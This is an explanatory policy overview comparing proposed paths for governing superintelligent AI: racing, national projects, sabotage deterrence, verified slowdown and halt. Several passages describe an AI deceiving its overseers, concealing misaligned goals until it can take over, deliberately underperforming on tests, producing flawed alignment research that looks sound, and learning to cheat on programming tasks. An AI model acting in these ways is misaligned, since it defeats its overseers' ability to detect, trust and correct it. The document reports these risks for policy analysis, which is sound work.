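# Policy options for steering the development of superintelligent AI

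## Superintelligence, the race to build it, and the paths proposed

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly working towards AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks, and that many experts think they will get there within a few years. Writers disagree sharply about what governments should do. Some want the United States to reach superintelligence first. Others want it to agree with China on slower, supervised development, or to stop work on the most advanced ("frontier") models until developers understand what they are building. Still others would regulate the companies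 only through ordinary law and focus on defences against misuse.

Two more terms come up in nearly every proposal. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Compute means the chips, and the calculations they perform, that developers use to train and run AI. Compute interests policymakers because it is physical. Software can cross a border in seconds, but training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in data centres big enough to see from space, and only a handful of factories make the chips, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. A government that keeps track of the chips and the buildings therefore has some grip on AI progress, a line of reasoning that Hamamoto (2026) sets out in *What Is AI 2040?*

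### When AI does the research

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If this loop runs without any human involvement, it is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Companies have automated part of their research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and conduct experiments. On some projects, the agents also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

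The best current example of AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent research organisation, examined how much the company's own AI systems were speeding up its work. In November 2026 it reported that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of progress implies more than a doubling of research speed, because progress also depends on compute and data, which AI help does not directly speed up, and because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

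Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, which the company crosses when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away.

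*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports evidence on the other side. The research group Epoch AI asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's performance gain. This result is compatible with METR's, because Epoch tested agents working alone on one hard, open-ended problem, while METR looked at a whole company in which people choose the problems and AI does a growing share of the labour. Together, the two results suggest that in late 2026 AI makes research much faster but does not yet replace the researchers who come up with the ideas.

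Forecasts of what comes next vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario that a US nonprofit released in July 2026, assumes that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if nobody intervened. In the branch where nobody does, AI automates coding in early 2030, and software research for AI runs at 5 times its present speed. The research runs at 25 times its present speed by the middle of that year and 250 times by late 2030, when AI outclasses top human experts in general. When superintelligence arrives in early 2031, the speedup is 10,000 times. The figures are fictional, and nobody has measured anything like them, but they show why *AI 2040* treats superintelligence as well beyond top-expert-level AI, which matches or beats the best human experts. The scenario's recommended plan would hold AI at that top-expert level for years.

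Many people reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz, who quotes Lee's comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees with him about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who thinks it is far off should oppose making large sacrifices to slow it down.

### Why it is hard to slow down alone

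A leading AI company would find it hard to pause because its competitors are close behind. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted gaps of three to nine months between the leading US developers during 2025. Hamamoto reports that when the team checked its forecasts against events, the actual gap was zero to two months. A developer that stopped for a few months to investigate a safety problem would probably have lost its lead by the time it resumed, and what it had learnt would then protect only its own models, which would now be second-best.

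Countries face a version of the same problem. Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that analysts in Washington keep insisting that if the United States slows or regulates AI by itself, China will carry on and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. Beijing also has reason to worry about what the United States might do with superintelligence if it got there first, so the two governments could end up in a race even if neither wants one.

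How much a country would lose by slowing down alone is debatable. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match it, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Still, people in the industry who want a slowdown have mostly asked for a collective one. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

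### Takeover and concentrated power

Most proposals mainly address two dangers. The more widely discussed is takeover risk, the chance that misaligned AI systems, meaning those with the wrong goals, permanently take power from humans. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this risk is hard to manage because the failure can stay hidden. A very capable system might recognise that it has the wrong goals and conceal this until it no longer needed to, and developers can't find such a fault by waiting to see whether it causes a catastrophe. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers.

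The other danger is extreme concentration of power. Perfect alignment would not remove it, because whoever an obedient superintelligence obeyed would control what it did. Kokotajlo argues that a president cannot realistically use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of his own country, since the weapons are useless for internal politics, but that superintelligence would be good at internal politics, as it would be at everything else. A company's chief executive might have the same opportunity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay about the decisions that very fast progress would force on the world, includes AI-enabled autocracies among its "grand challenges". Alexander summarizes the two bad endings as "oligarchy or extinction".

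Barnett and Scher add two more risks, misuse (for instance, by terrorists who get help with a biological weapon) and war between great powers over AI. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on *AI 2040*, also mentions mass job loss and governments having too little time to work out policy. People who fear misuse most will care about defences when they compare paths, while those who fear takeover most will care about time.

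### The paths side by side

Time is also the easiest thing to compare. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors of *AI 2040*, estimated how long each of its lettered plans would leave between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over, supposing that the United States attempted the plan from early 2029. A race at nearly full speed leaves about one year. The other plans add to that year, by very different amounts:

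| Path | Who acts | Time bought, compared with a full-speed race | Political will needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build first, full speed (Plan D) | AI companies | None | Almost none |
| Build first, spend some of the lead on safety (Plan C) | The leading company, perhaps with US regulators | About 1 month, or 6 months with regulation | One company's leadership, or new US rules |
| Build first, sabotage China's programme (Plan B) | US government | About 1 year with cyberattacks, 2 with physical attacks | High in Washington, and a readiness to risk war |
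| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | United States and China, then most other states | About 5 years | Very high in both capitals, for a decade or more |
| Halt (Plan S) | A coalition led by the United States and China | A few years at least, possibly decades | Very high, for as long as the halt lasts |
| Light-touch path | Companies, under ordinary regulation | None by design | Little |

Build-first paths aim to reach superintelligence before rivals do, whether or not they use some of their lead for safety. A verified slowdown is an agreement under which rival states raise AI capability gradually and check each other's compliance. The five extra years that Lifland counts for a slowdown and the ten-year delay in the title of *AI 2040* measure different intervals. Lifland's count stops at AI capable of takeover, whereas the *AI 2040* scenario pauses in 2035 and lets progress toward superintelligence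 resume only in 2040.

A halt stops the advance of frontier AI until stated conditions are met. Lifland gave no estimate for a halt. Barnett and Scher, who favour one, think reaching the required level of understanding could take decades of research. Both also worked with Abecassis and other colleagues on MIRI's proposal for an international agreement, which would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research while leaving current, safe applications available.

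The light-touch path leaves development to companies under ordinary, mostly reactive regulation. In practice it can look just like a full-speed race, and the Plan D chapter of *AI 2040* opens with a president who promises "light-touch AI regulation". But supporters of a race want to build superintelligence first, while supporters of light regulation may not care who is first, may doubt that the race has a finish line, and may expect society's defences to improve along with the technology.

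### Four classifications and their letters

Several groups have sorted these options by different criteria. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks five plans by the amount of political will and the lead time it provides for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years of lead time. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan D has very little institutional support, so a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, rising to 75 per cent under Plan E.

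Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, which helps explain why its plans have letters like his. In *AI 2040*, however, each letter stands for a course the United States might choose in 2029, and the meaning of Plan B changes most. Greenblatt's version requires only that the government obtain a lead of a year or more and use it for safety work. In *AI 2040*, Plan B is "Fight China", in which the US government merges the major US labs into one project under the president's ultimate control and sabotages the Chinese programme. A reader who supports Greenblatt's Plan B may therefore strongly oppose the one in *AI 2040*.

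Plan C requires less in *AI 2040*, where a slowdown of one month is enough to qualify, than in Greenblatt's scheme, where the leading company has months to spend. *AI 2040* also has a separate "C+" for slowdowns of at least two months that rest on domestic regulation. Plan D describes much the same world in both schemes, but Greenblatt asks what a few safety researchers can achieve when their employer is barely interested, while *AI 2040* describes the national policy around them, a race in which developers devote at least 1 per cent of resources to safety. Anything below that counts as Plan E. Plan S, "Shut it all down", takes at least as much political will as Plan A, so it does not rank below Plan E. It has no counterpart on Greenblatt's list.

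The names can also mislead. The *AI 2040* website calls Plan A "Verified Slowdown", but the appendix to the PDF edition uses "The Slowdown" as the heading of the Plan C chapter. Hamamoto lists both sets of names. In commentary, "the slowdown" without a plan letter could mean a decade-long treaty or a pause of a few weeks at one company.

MIRI's *Summary* describes four trajectories as possible geopolitical responses to advanced AI, so they include situations that nobody would necessarily choose. In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop AI development and probably use them later. In the US National Project, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Light-Touch leaves most decisions to the companies, which MIRI considered close to the state of affairs in April 2026. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another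 back by threatening to wreck any AI project that gets too far ahead. This keeps all of them slow, whereas in Plan B one country sabotages another to stay ahead. None of the four trajectories is specifically a verified slowdown, in which the parties keep raising capability together. The monitoring that an off switch requires would also work for such a slowdown, but MIRI's own plan leads to a halt.

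In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh sorts plans by method and considers the circumstances in which each could work. Under dominance, one country, through its government or a leading company, gets far enough ahead to set the terms. Relinquishment is a temporary moratorium above certain capability levels. Immunization lets development continue and makes society harder to hurt. Standardization gives an international body the power to inspect computing facilities and monitor training, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under coproduction, several countries build frontier AI in a joint venture. Neither set of lettered plans includes this option. Although Plan A is cooperative, it keeps competing companies in many countries.

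The nearest equivalents are these:

| Path | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project | MIRI | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build first, full speed | D, E | D | Light-Touch, or US National Project if the state takes charge | Dominance |
| Build first, spend the lead | C | C, C+ | None | Dominance |
| Build first, led by government | B, without the sabotage | B | US National Project | Dominance |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | None | None | Threat of Sabotage | Part of standardization |
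| Verified slowdown | A | A | None | Standardization |
| Halt | None | S | Off Switch and Halt | Relinquishment |
| Light-touch path | D or E | D | Light-Touch | Immunization |
| Joint international project | None | None | None | Coproduction |

A country can combine these paths or move between them. Parikh suggests that a moratorium could serve as a bridge to international standards, or that a joint project could develop within a dominant coalition. *AI 2040* also combines paths. Its verified slowdown begins in 2029 with a pause on all new training runs, and a later pause, when AI reaches the level of top experts, could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

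## Building it first: company races, national projects and threats of sabotage

The argument for building superintelligence first is that if somebody is going to build it soon anyway, it is better for the builder to be careful, or at least to answer to voters. This supports a policy only if the front-runner is really ahead, can stay ahead, will spend part of its lead on safety, and will make good use of the power it wins. A government-led race (Plan B) needs all four conditions to hold. In a full-speed race (Plan D), nobody spends a lead on safety, so a good outcome depends on alignment turning out to be easy, or on a few people achieving a great deal with very little.

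### What companies would do with a lead

Plan D is roughly what happens by default. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes private labs racing each other under very limited government oversight. The leading company isn't worried about alignment, but a handful of its employees are, and they get a small share of the compute. Greenblatt would have them focus on extracting useful safety research from the company's AI systems and on preparing a "handoff", when people entrust AI with aligning later systems because they can no longer keep up with the work themselves.

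In Plan C the leading company cares somewhat about alignment. It gathers as much compute as it can, races until late in development, and then uses its lead for safety work. Greenblatt assumes a lead of two to nine months and expects the handoff to be quick and possibly "janky". AI systems would do most of the research, and thousands of copies working around the clock could do years' worth of human work in those few months. But somebody has to judge whether the results are right, and a misaligned system could produce alignment research that looks good but is flawed.

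Companies have held only short leads. In 2025 the gap between US developers was zero to two months, which at most reaches the bottom of Greenblatt's range. A two-month lead would still satisfy the looser definition of Plan C in *AI 2040*, but the company would have to know it was that far ahead. That may be difficult because, as Marsh points out, a significant share of frontier development already happens in secret.

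The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. Its best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger but continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil. This is speculation about motives, though some of the executives' own writing is consistent with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed fitting a decade's research into a year or a month. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes both men as evidence that most frontier companies plan to automate AI research fully.

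Yet some people at the frontier companies want a slower pace. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted over 1,300 frontier-company employees among the signers of the July 2026 open letter, and Amodei himself has published an essay called "We must pace the frontier". But the employees asked for international coordination, which would bind their competitors as well, and did not promise that their own companies would slow down first. The leading US developers have been too close together to test whether a company with a comfortable lead would slow down, so it would be unfair to conclude that it would refuse.

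Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people who want to reduce takeover risk should put most of their effort into improving Plans C and D. Marsh agrees that one of those two is the most likely outcome and thinks Plan A is the least likely, but wants early US policy to push the world towards Plans A and B. Their advice is compatible because it suits people in different positions. A safety researcher at an AI company can help improve Plan D this year, while a congressional staffer has more influence over whether the country ends up in Plan D.

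### A government that takes charge

Plan B requires a US government that takes superintelligence seriously and has no strong agreement with China. In Marsh's version, the government builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AI that people can still control, and then uses up the lead on automated alignment research. It works with AI projects that are willing to cooperate and sabotages those that aren't, including Chinese ones. Marsh calls this strategy "burn the lead", but SmarterX, an industry blog, uses the phrase for Plan C in its summary of *AI 2040*. Greenblatt's one to three years of lead time is in line with Lifland's estimate of how much time sabotage would gain.

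Barnett and Scher describe a US national project in which the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development by nationalising companies, setting up its own laboratory or forming a public-private partnership. To bring in reluctant American firms, it might use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Foreign projects might join in return for access to the technology, or under threat of sanctions. The project would then automate AI research and build AI far more capable than human experts. One possible goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a military superiority so large that the United States could stop dangerous AI development everywhere else and perhaps impose its values. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, the usual comparisons, each cost about half a per cent of US GDP in their peak years.

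Plan B uses a lead for safety, while the national project uses it to gain control over other countries. A government might start with the first aim and end up with the second, because Plan B has no natural end. Marsh sees four ways out of the race, none of them attractive. The United States could build a decisive advantage that humans control and impose its will on China and everyone else. It could hand over early to superhuman AI systems that might be misaligned. China could notice either attempt and escalate, possibly as far as a world war. Or the two governments could make a deal later, when years of hostile chip production had made it harder to verify and each knew less about the other. Marsh thinks the existential risk under Plan A is at most half that under Plan B, and that Plans C and D are worse still.

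Barnett and Scher list seven ways for a national project to fail, in rough order of when they would occur:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
3. The project provokes a war, or each side sabotages the other.
4. Progress stalls, because there isn't enough compute or automated research yields less than hoped.
5. The AI turns out to be misaligned.
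6. Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, for instance because it cannot prevent a nuclear second strike.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government is so afraid of abuse that it doesn't dare use what it has built.

Any one of these is enough to defeat the project's aims, so it has to avoid them all. As an illustration, if a project had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each hurdle, and the hurdles were independent, it would get past all seven about one time in five. The hurdles aren't independent, since a long lead would help with several, but the example shows how someone can be confident about each step and still pessimistic about the whole.

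The project might be less dangerous if it aimed at a specific strategic capability. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the project, suggest that it could then stop at weaker AI than if it built superintelligence first and looked for a use afterwards. For example, AI workers that could replace human employees might give the United States a large economic advantage without any further rise in capability.

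### How far ahead is the United States?

How far apart the United States and China are depends on what one measures. Anthropic, itself one of the competitors, argues in an essay setting out two scenarios for 2028 that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute", thanks to their own innovation and to US export controls on chips. It mainly advises them not to squander this lead. In AI capability, the forecasters Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney judged in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart.

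Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a small lead could become an enormous one once AI conducts research without human help, because the first country to get there could expand its research effort so much that its rivals would never catch up. Chips would then matter more than the present gap between models. But the leader could gain this larger lead only by running the intelligence explosion it wanted time to prepare for. Plan B tries to avoid this problem by stopping partway, at the most capable system people can still control, but someone would have to recognise that point while progress is at its fastest.

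A government might not know how large its lead was. Barnett and Scher explain that testing Chinese models wouldn't settle the matter, because a developer could make a model underperform on purpose, or the model could do so itself. Developers can also "password-lock" a model so that outsiders get less help from it, and researchers have no general method for finding the limits of what a model can do. The US government would need to know how many advanced chips China makes, how many it smuggles in and whether it has a secret project. A president who overestimated the lead might use up months that the country didn't have, and one who underestimated it would race for no reason.

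A lead in AI is hard to keep. A trained model is a file of numbers, called "weights", and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed programme would require, warns that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as "remarkably lax". American companies also give away some of their advantage when they publish models and training techniques. And if Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, a faster American programme would also speed up China's somewhat.

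Export controls are the main tool for widening the US lead over China, and even people who want a deal with China disagree about them. IFP recommends tighter controls on chipmaking equipment because a longer lead would give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Marsh accepts that a deal would look better to China if it expected to lose a race, but argues that the United States would have less reason to offer one if it expected to win, and that measures that help it race also make China more afraid. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether the controls do more good than harm. Barnett and Scher add that scarcity may have pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently and build up a domestic supply, which would make the controls less effective each year.

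### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that countries would not stand by while a rival built superintelligence. A country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that undermined nuclear deterrence, and its rivals couldn't rely on promises of restraint. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Rivals would therefore threaten to wreck the project before it was finished, and would carry out the threat if they had to.

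The three authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The main trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out research and development entirely on their own. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing AI research. The paper's appendix also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among the critical capabilities. The response would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to back down, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and then broader hostilities.

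The threat is plausible because frontier AI projects are currently easy to damage. Training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that builders can't easily put them underground. Few suppliers can make the best chips, and a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. A project could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow it down.

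The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a government less reason to race for dominance and more reason to accept inspections that would prove it isn't racing. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement lasting some years, from which states could move to proper verification. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a related idea, mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the parties to a treaty destroy each other's data centres if the treaty breaks down.

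MAIM is hard to reconcile with a national project, because anyone who wants the United States to win will want its laboratories secured against Chinese spies and saboteurs. Under MAIM, heavy protection can look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence, and "Superintelligence Strategy" advises against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow target, with security good enough to keep the models away from terrorists but poor enough for Chinese intelligence to see what is going on and interfere with it.

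### Can anyone see the red line?

A deterrent needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has such a trigger, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but that AI development has no equivalent. Jason Ross Arnold also warns, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that states have a poor view of rival AI programmes and could be caught off guard by a sudden jump in capability.

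The most systematic version is David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), which checks the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern red lines. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, other states must be able to monitor whether the line has been crossed, and the parties must be able to communicate clearly where it is. Abecassis finds fully automated research a poor line because it comes so late. Once research is automated, it might move too fast for anyone to respond, and the AI systems that make this possible also do ordinary programming. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Moving the line back to the capabilities that lead up to automation doesn't help much, because developers themselves can't predict what the next model will do, and a model can improve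 considerably after its main training is over.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves enough time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. States could start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks or by using mild sabotage to communicate it.

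The power-grid comparison is limited because a blackout is a public event with a date, while research automation has so far been gradual, as Abecassis expected in April 2025. In late 2026 AI agents were doing a growing share of the work inside AI companies, but people still chose the priorities, so by Hendrycks's definition nobody had crossed the line. To use a year's warning, an intelligence officer in Beijing would have had to know when the year began, which would have meant working out from outside how much of the remaining human involvement was real.

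Abecassis also finds the argument circular. The paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But a threat tied to the red line has little force until states can see whether a rival has crossed it, and they need inspections to see that. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but that looks more like blackmail, and rivals would have strong reason to resist it.

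### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Even if the line is clear and China sees the United States cross it, Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay the project. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in different makes and belong to different organisations, and an operator who notices an attack can switch off the power. In the strategic role-playing exercises he had seen, the two countries regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress on both sides but never stopped it. He admits that the sample is small.

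Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, raised a different difficulty. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well try to continue.

Let G be what a state gains by getting superintelligence first, compared with stopping, and p the chance that its project survives sabotage. If failure leaves the state no worse off than stopping would, trying has an expected gain of pG, which is positive however small p is. To deter the attempt, rivals must punish failure with a loss K large enough that (1 − p)K exceeds pG. If the chance of success is one in ten, K must be more than a ninth of G. When G is domination of the world, losing some data centres probably doesn't come close to that. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial, which only blocks the project, to punishment, which means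 attacking other things the state values and carries a much greater risk of war.

Real governments may be easier to deter than this formula implies. As Abecassis acknowledges, leaders are often risk-averse and might not stake an enormous investment on a small chance of success. Fear of losing control of the AI also reduces G, possibly to very little for a government that takes takeover risk seriously. Fear of a rival's success, however, makes governments harder to deter.

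Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman's team that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. They argue that a state that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at especially risky methods might steer it towards safer ones. And if it ignored warnings, refused talks and fortified its data centres, other countries would at least know its intentions. They think that in practice a state that foresaw all this would hold back. The reply is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim. Slowing a race and clarifying intentions is useful, but less so than keeping everybody below the danger level.

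### Escalation

The other common complaint is that a doctrine of sabotage would start a war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and fear that a government with poor intelligence would strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that disrupting it is self-defence. They also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous with or without a doctrine, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that explicit escalation ladders and shared monitoring would make such a war less likely.

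The danger exists even without a doctrine, but a doctrine could make it worse if it persuaded governments to prepare attacks, and to regard them as normal, before anyone had built the monitoring that is supposed to restrain them. Cyber commands can plan sabotage on their own authority, while inspections need a rival's consent, so the destabilising preparations for attack will probably come before the monitoring.

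Barnett and Scher are more sympathetic to MAIM than to a national project, and they suggest ways to improve it. Countries could permit monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights, or agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They could also dismantle some data centres and chip factories, so that a country that broke the agreement would need longer to build superintelligence. With enough of these changes, MAIM becomes hard to distinguish from the international off switch that MIRI wants. But two countries that no longer feared each other might still rush to superintelligence for the money and build a misaligned one, and no deterrent would prevent this.

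### MIRI's verdict and the case for a democratic lead

Barnett and Scher rate their four scenarios on the dangers they consider most serious. One of these is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with bad values or a bad regime, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
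| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. The researchers credit a national project with keeping dangerous models out of terrorists' hands and putting safeguards under one authority, which would also make the project easier to stop if the leadership changed its mind. But a race leaves little time to notice problems and less to solve them, and in their view it "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". An advanced system might pretend convincingly to be aligned, so the project could finish and declare success with a misaligned system.

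People who want democracies to lead can answer part of this. Anthropic argues that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, and that the leader must not be an authoritarian regime. Marsh prefers a deal, but also thinks the United States is on the whole more likely than China to use the resources of the far future wisely. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) disputes much of Amodei's reasoning but grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against MIRI's proposal that everyone stop together. To oppose that proposal, defenders of a lead have to argue that China would refuse or cheat.

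Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei himself warns in his essay that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control.

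The premise that the winner will use power well is the hardest to test in advance, and efforts to protect a lead make testing it harder. The AI Futures Project expects that, even with perfect alignment, a tiny group or one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Marsh notes that leaders in a government-led race could say that exclusive access was a strategic necessity and that transparency would slow the country down. Both claims might be true, but they would also be useful to anyone planning for the winner to rule.

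Most of these critics prefer another plan, but nobody has examined the build-first proposals as closely as Plan A. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2040*, observes that no competing proposal has a public scenario in nearly as much depth, and would like to see such scenarios written. Anyone writing a detailed account of a successful Plan B would have to explain how the lead survives espionage, what China does in the meantime and who decides when the AI is safe enough.

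It would also need an estimate of how long alignment takes. Barnett and Scher think the key problems could take years or decades to solve, so Greenblatt's one to three years would usually be too short. Plan B's supporters can reply that automated researchers would do decades of work in months. Late in 2026 the evidence for that was mixed. AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but when Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique on their own, they did far worse than human researchers. Alignment probably needs new ideas of that kind, and it has no clear score like the one Epoch used to judge the agents.

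## A verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

Alignment may take longer than any one country's lead would last. If so, the rivals would have to slow down together, and each would need to verify that the other was doing so. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how they could do this. In it, a deal made in 2029 delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040.

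The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of", but does not forecast that it will happen. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says that he and his co-authors put the chance of the world following Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 per cent. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while everyone else pursues their own interests, even when that means obstructing the United States. The story is therefore meant to show that, if an American president chose well, the plan could survive a China that cheats when it benefits from doing so, but it is not evidence of whether a president would choose well.

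| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two governments make a deal and pause new training runs |
| 2030 | The inspection system is ready |
| Early 2030s | The parties raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps |
| 2032–33 | GDP grows by about 85 per cent a year |
| 2033 | Citizens start to receive a dividend |
| 2035 | AI reaches top-expert level, and the parties pause again |
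| 2036–37 | Only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs |
| 2040 | The parties hand some powers to AI they consider aligned, and superintelligence follows |

### Four principles

The plan's first principle is to gain time. The agreement bans runaway intelligence explosions but lets AI keep improving at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. Today's models reason largely in readable text. A model that reasoned in an unreadable numerical form might be, say, five times as efficient, and a company in a race would be tempted to switch. Kokotajlo suggests that with more time, the company could keep the readable version and clean up its training data, which now includes some programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, so training rewards cheating.

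The second principle is total research transparency. Data centres that train models would publish their activity logs, so that anyone could see how developers had built each system and which alignment techniques they had used. The trained weights and the data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects that outside scientists could then help with safety, companies would find it hard to train hidden loyalties into their models, and other countries could see if someone was breaking the rules. He doesn't expect AI companies to publish voluntarily, because they regard their methods as their most valuable secrets, so governments would have to make them. If that proved impossible, he would be very happy with independent auditors who could check the underlying records, although the public would then have to trust the auditors.

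Publication is also hard to undo. One reader in the AI Futures Project's comment thread argued that policies should be easy to amend because everybody is so uncertain, and that no government can make published research secret again. Another worried that people could use newly published techniques to upgrade models whose weights anyone can already download. If they are right, publication conflicts with the plan's otherwise consistent effort to keep its options open.

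The third principle is to spread AI broadly, which follows mostly from the first two. If no company can race ahead or keep its research secret, others will catch up. By the mid-2030s, dozens of companies in many countries have roughly equal systems. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, the reverse of what they are doing now.

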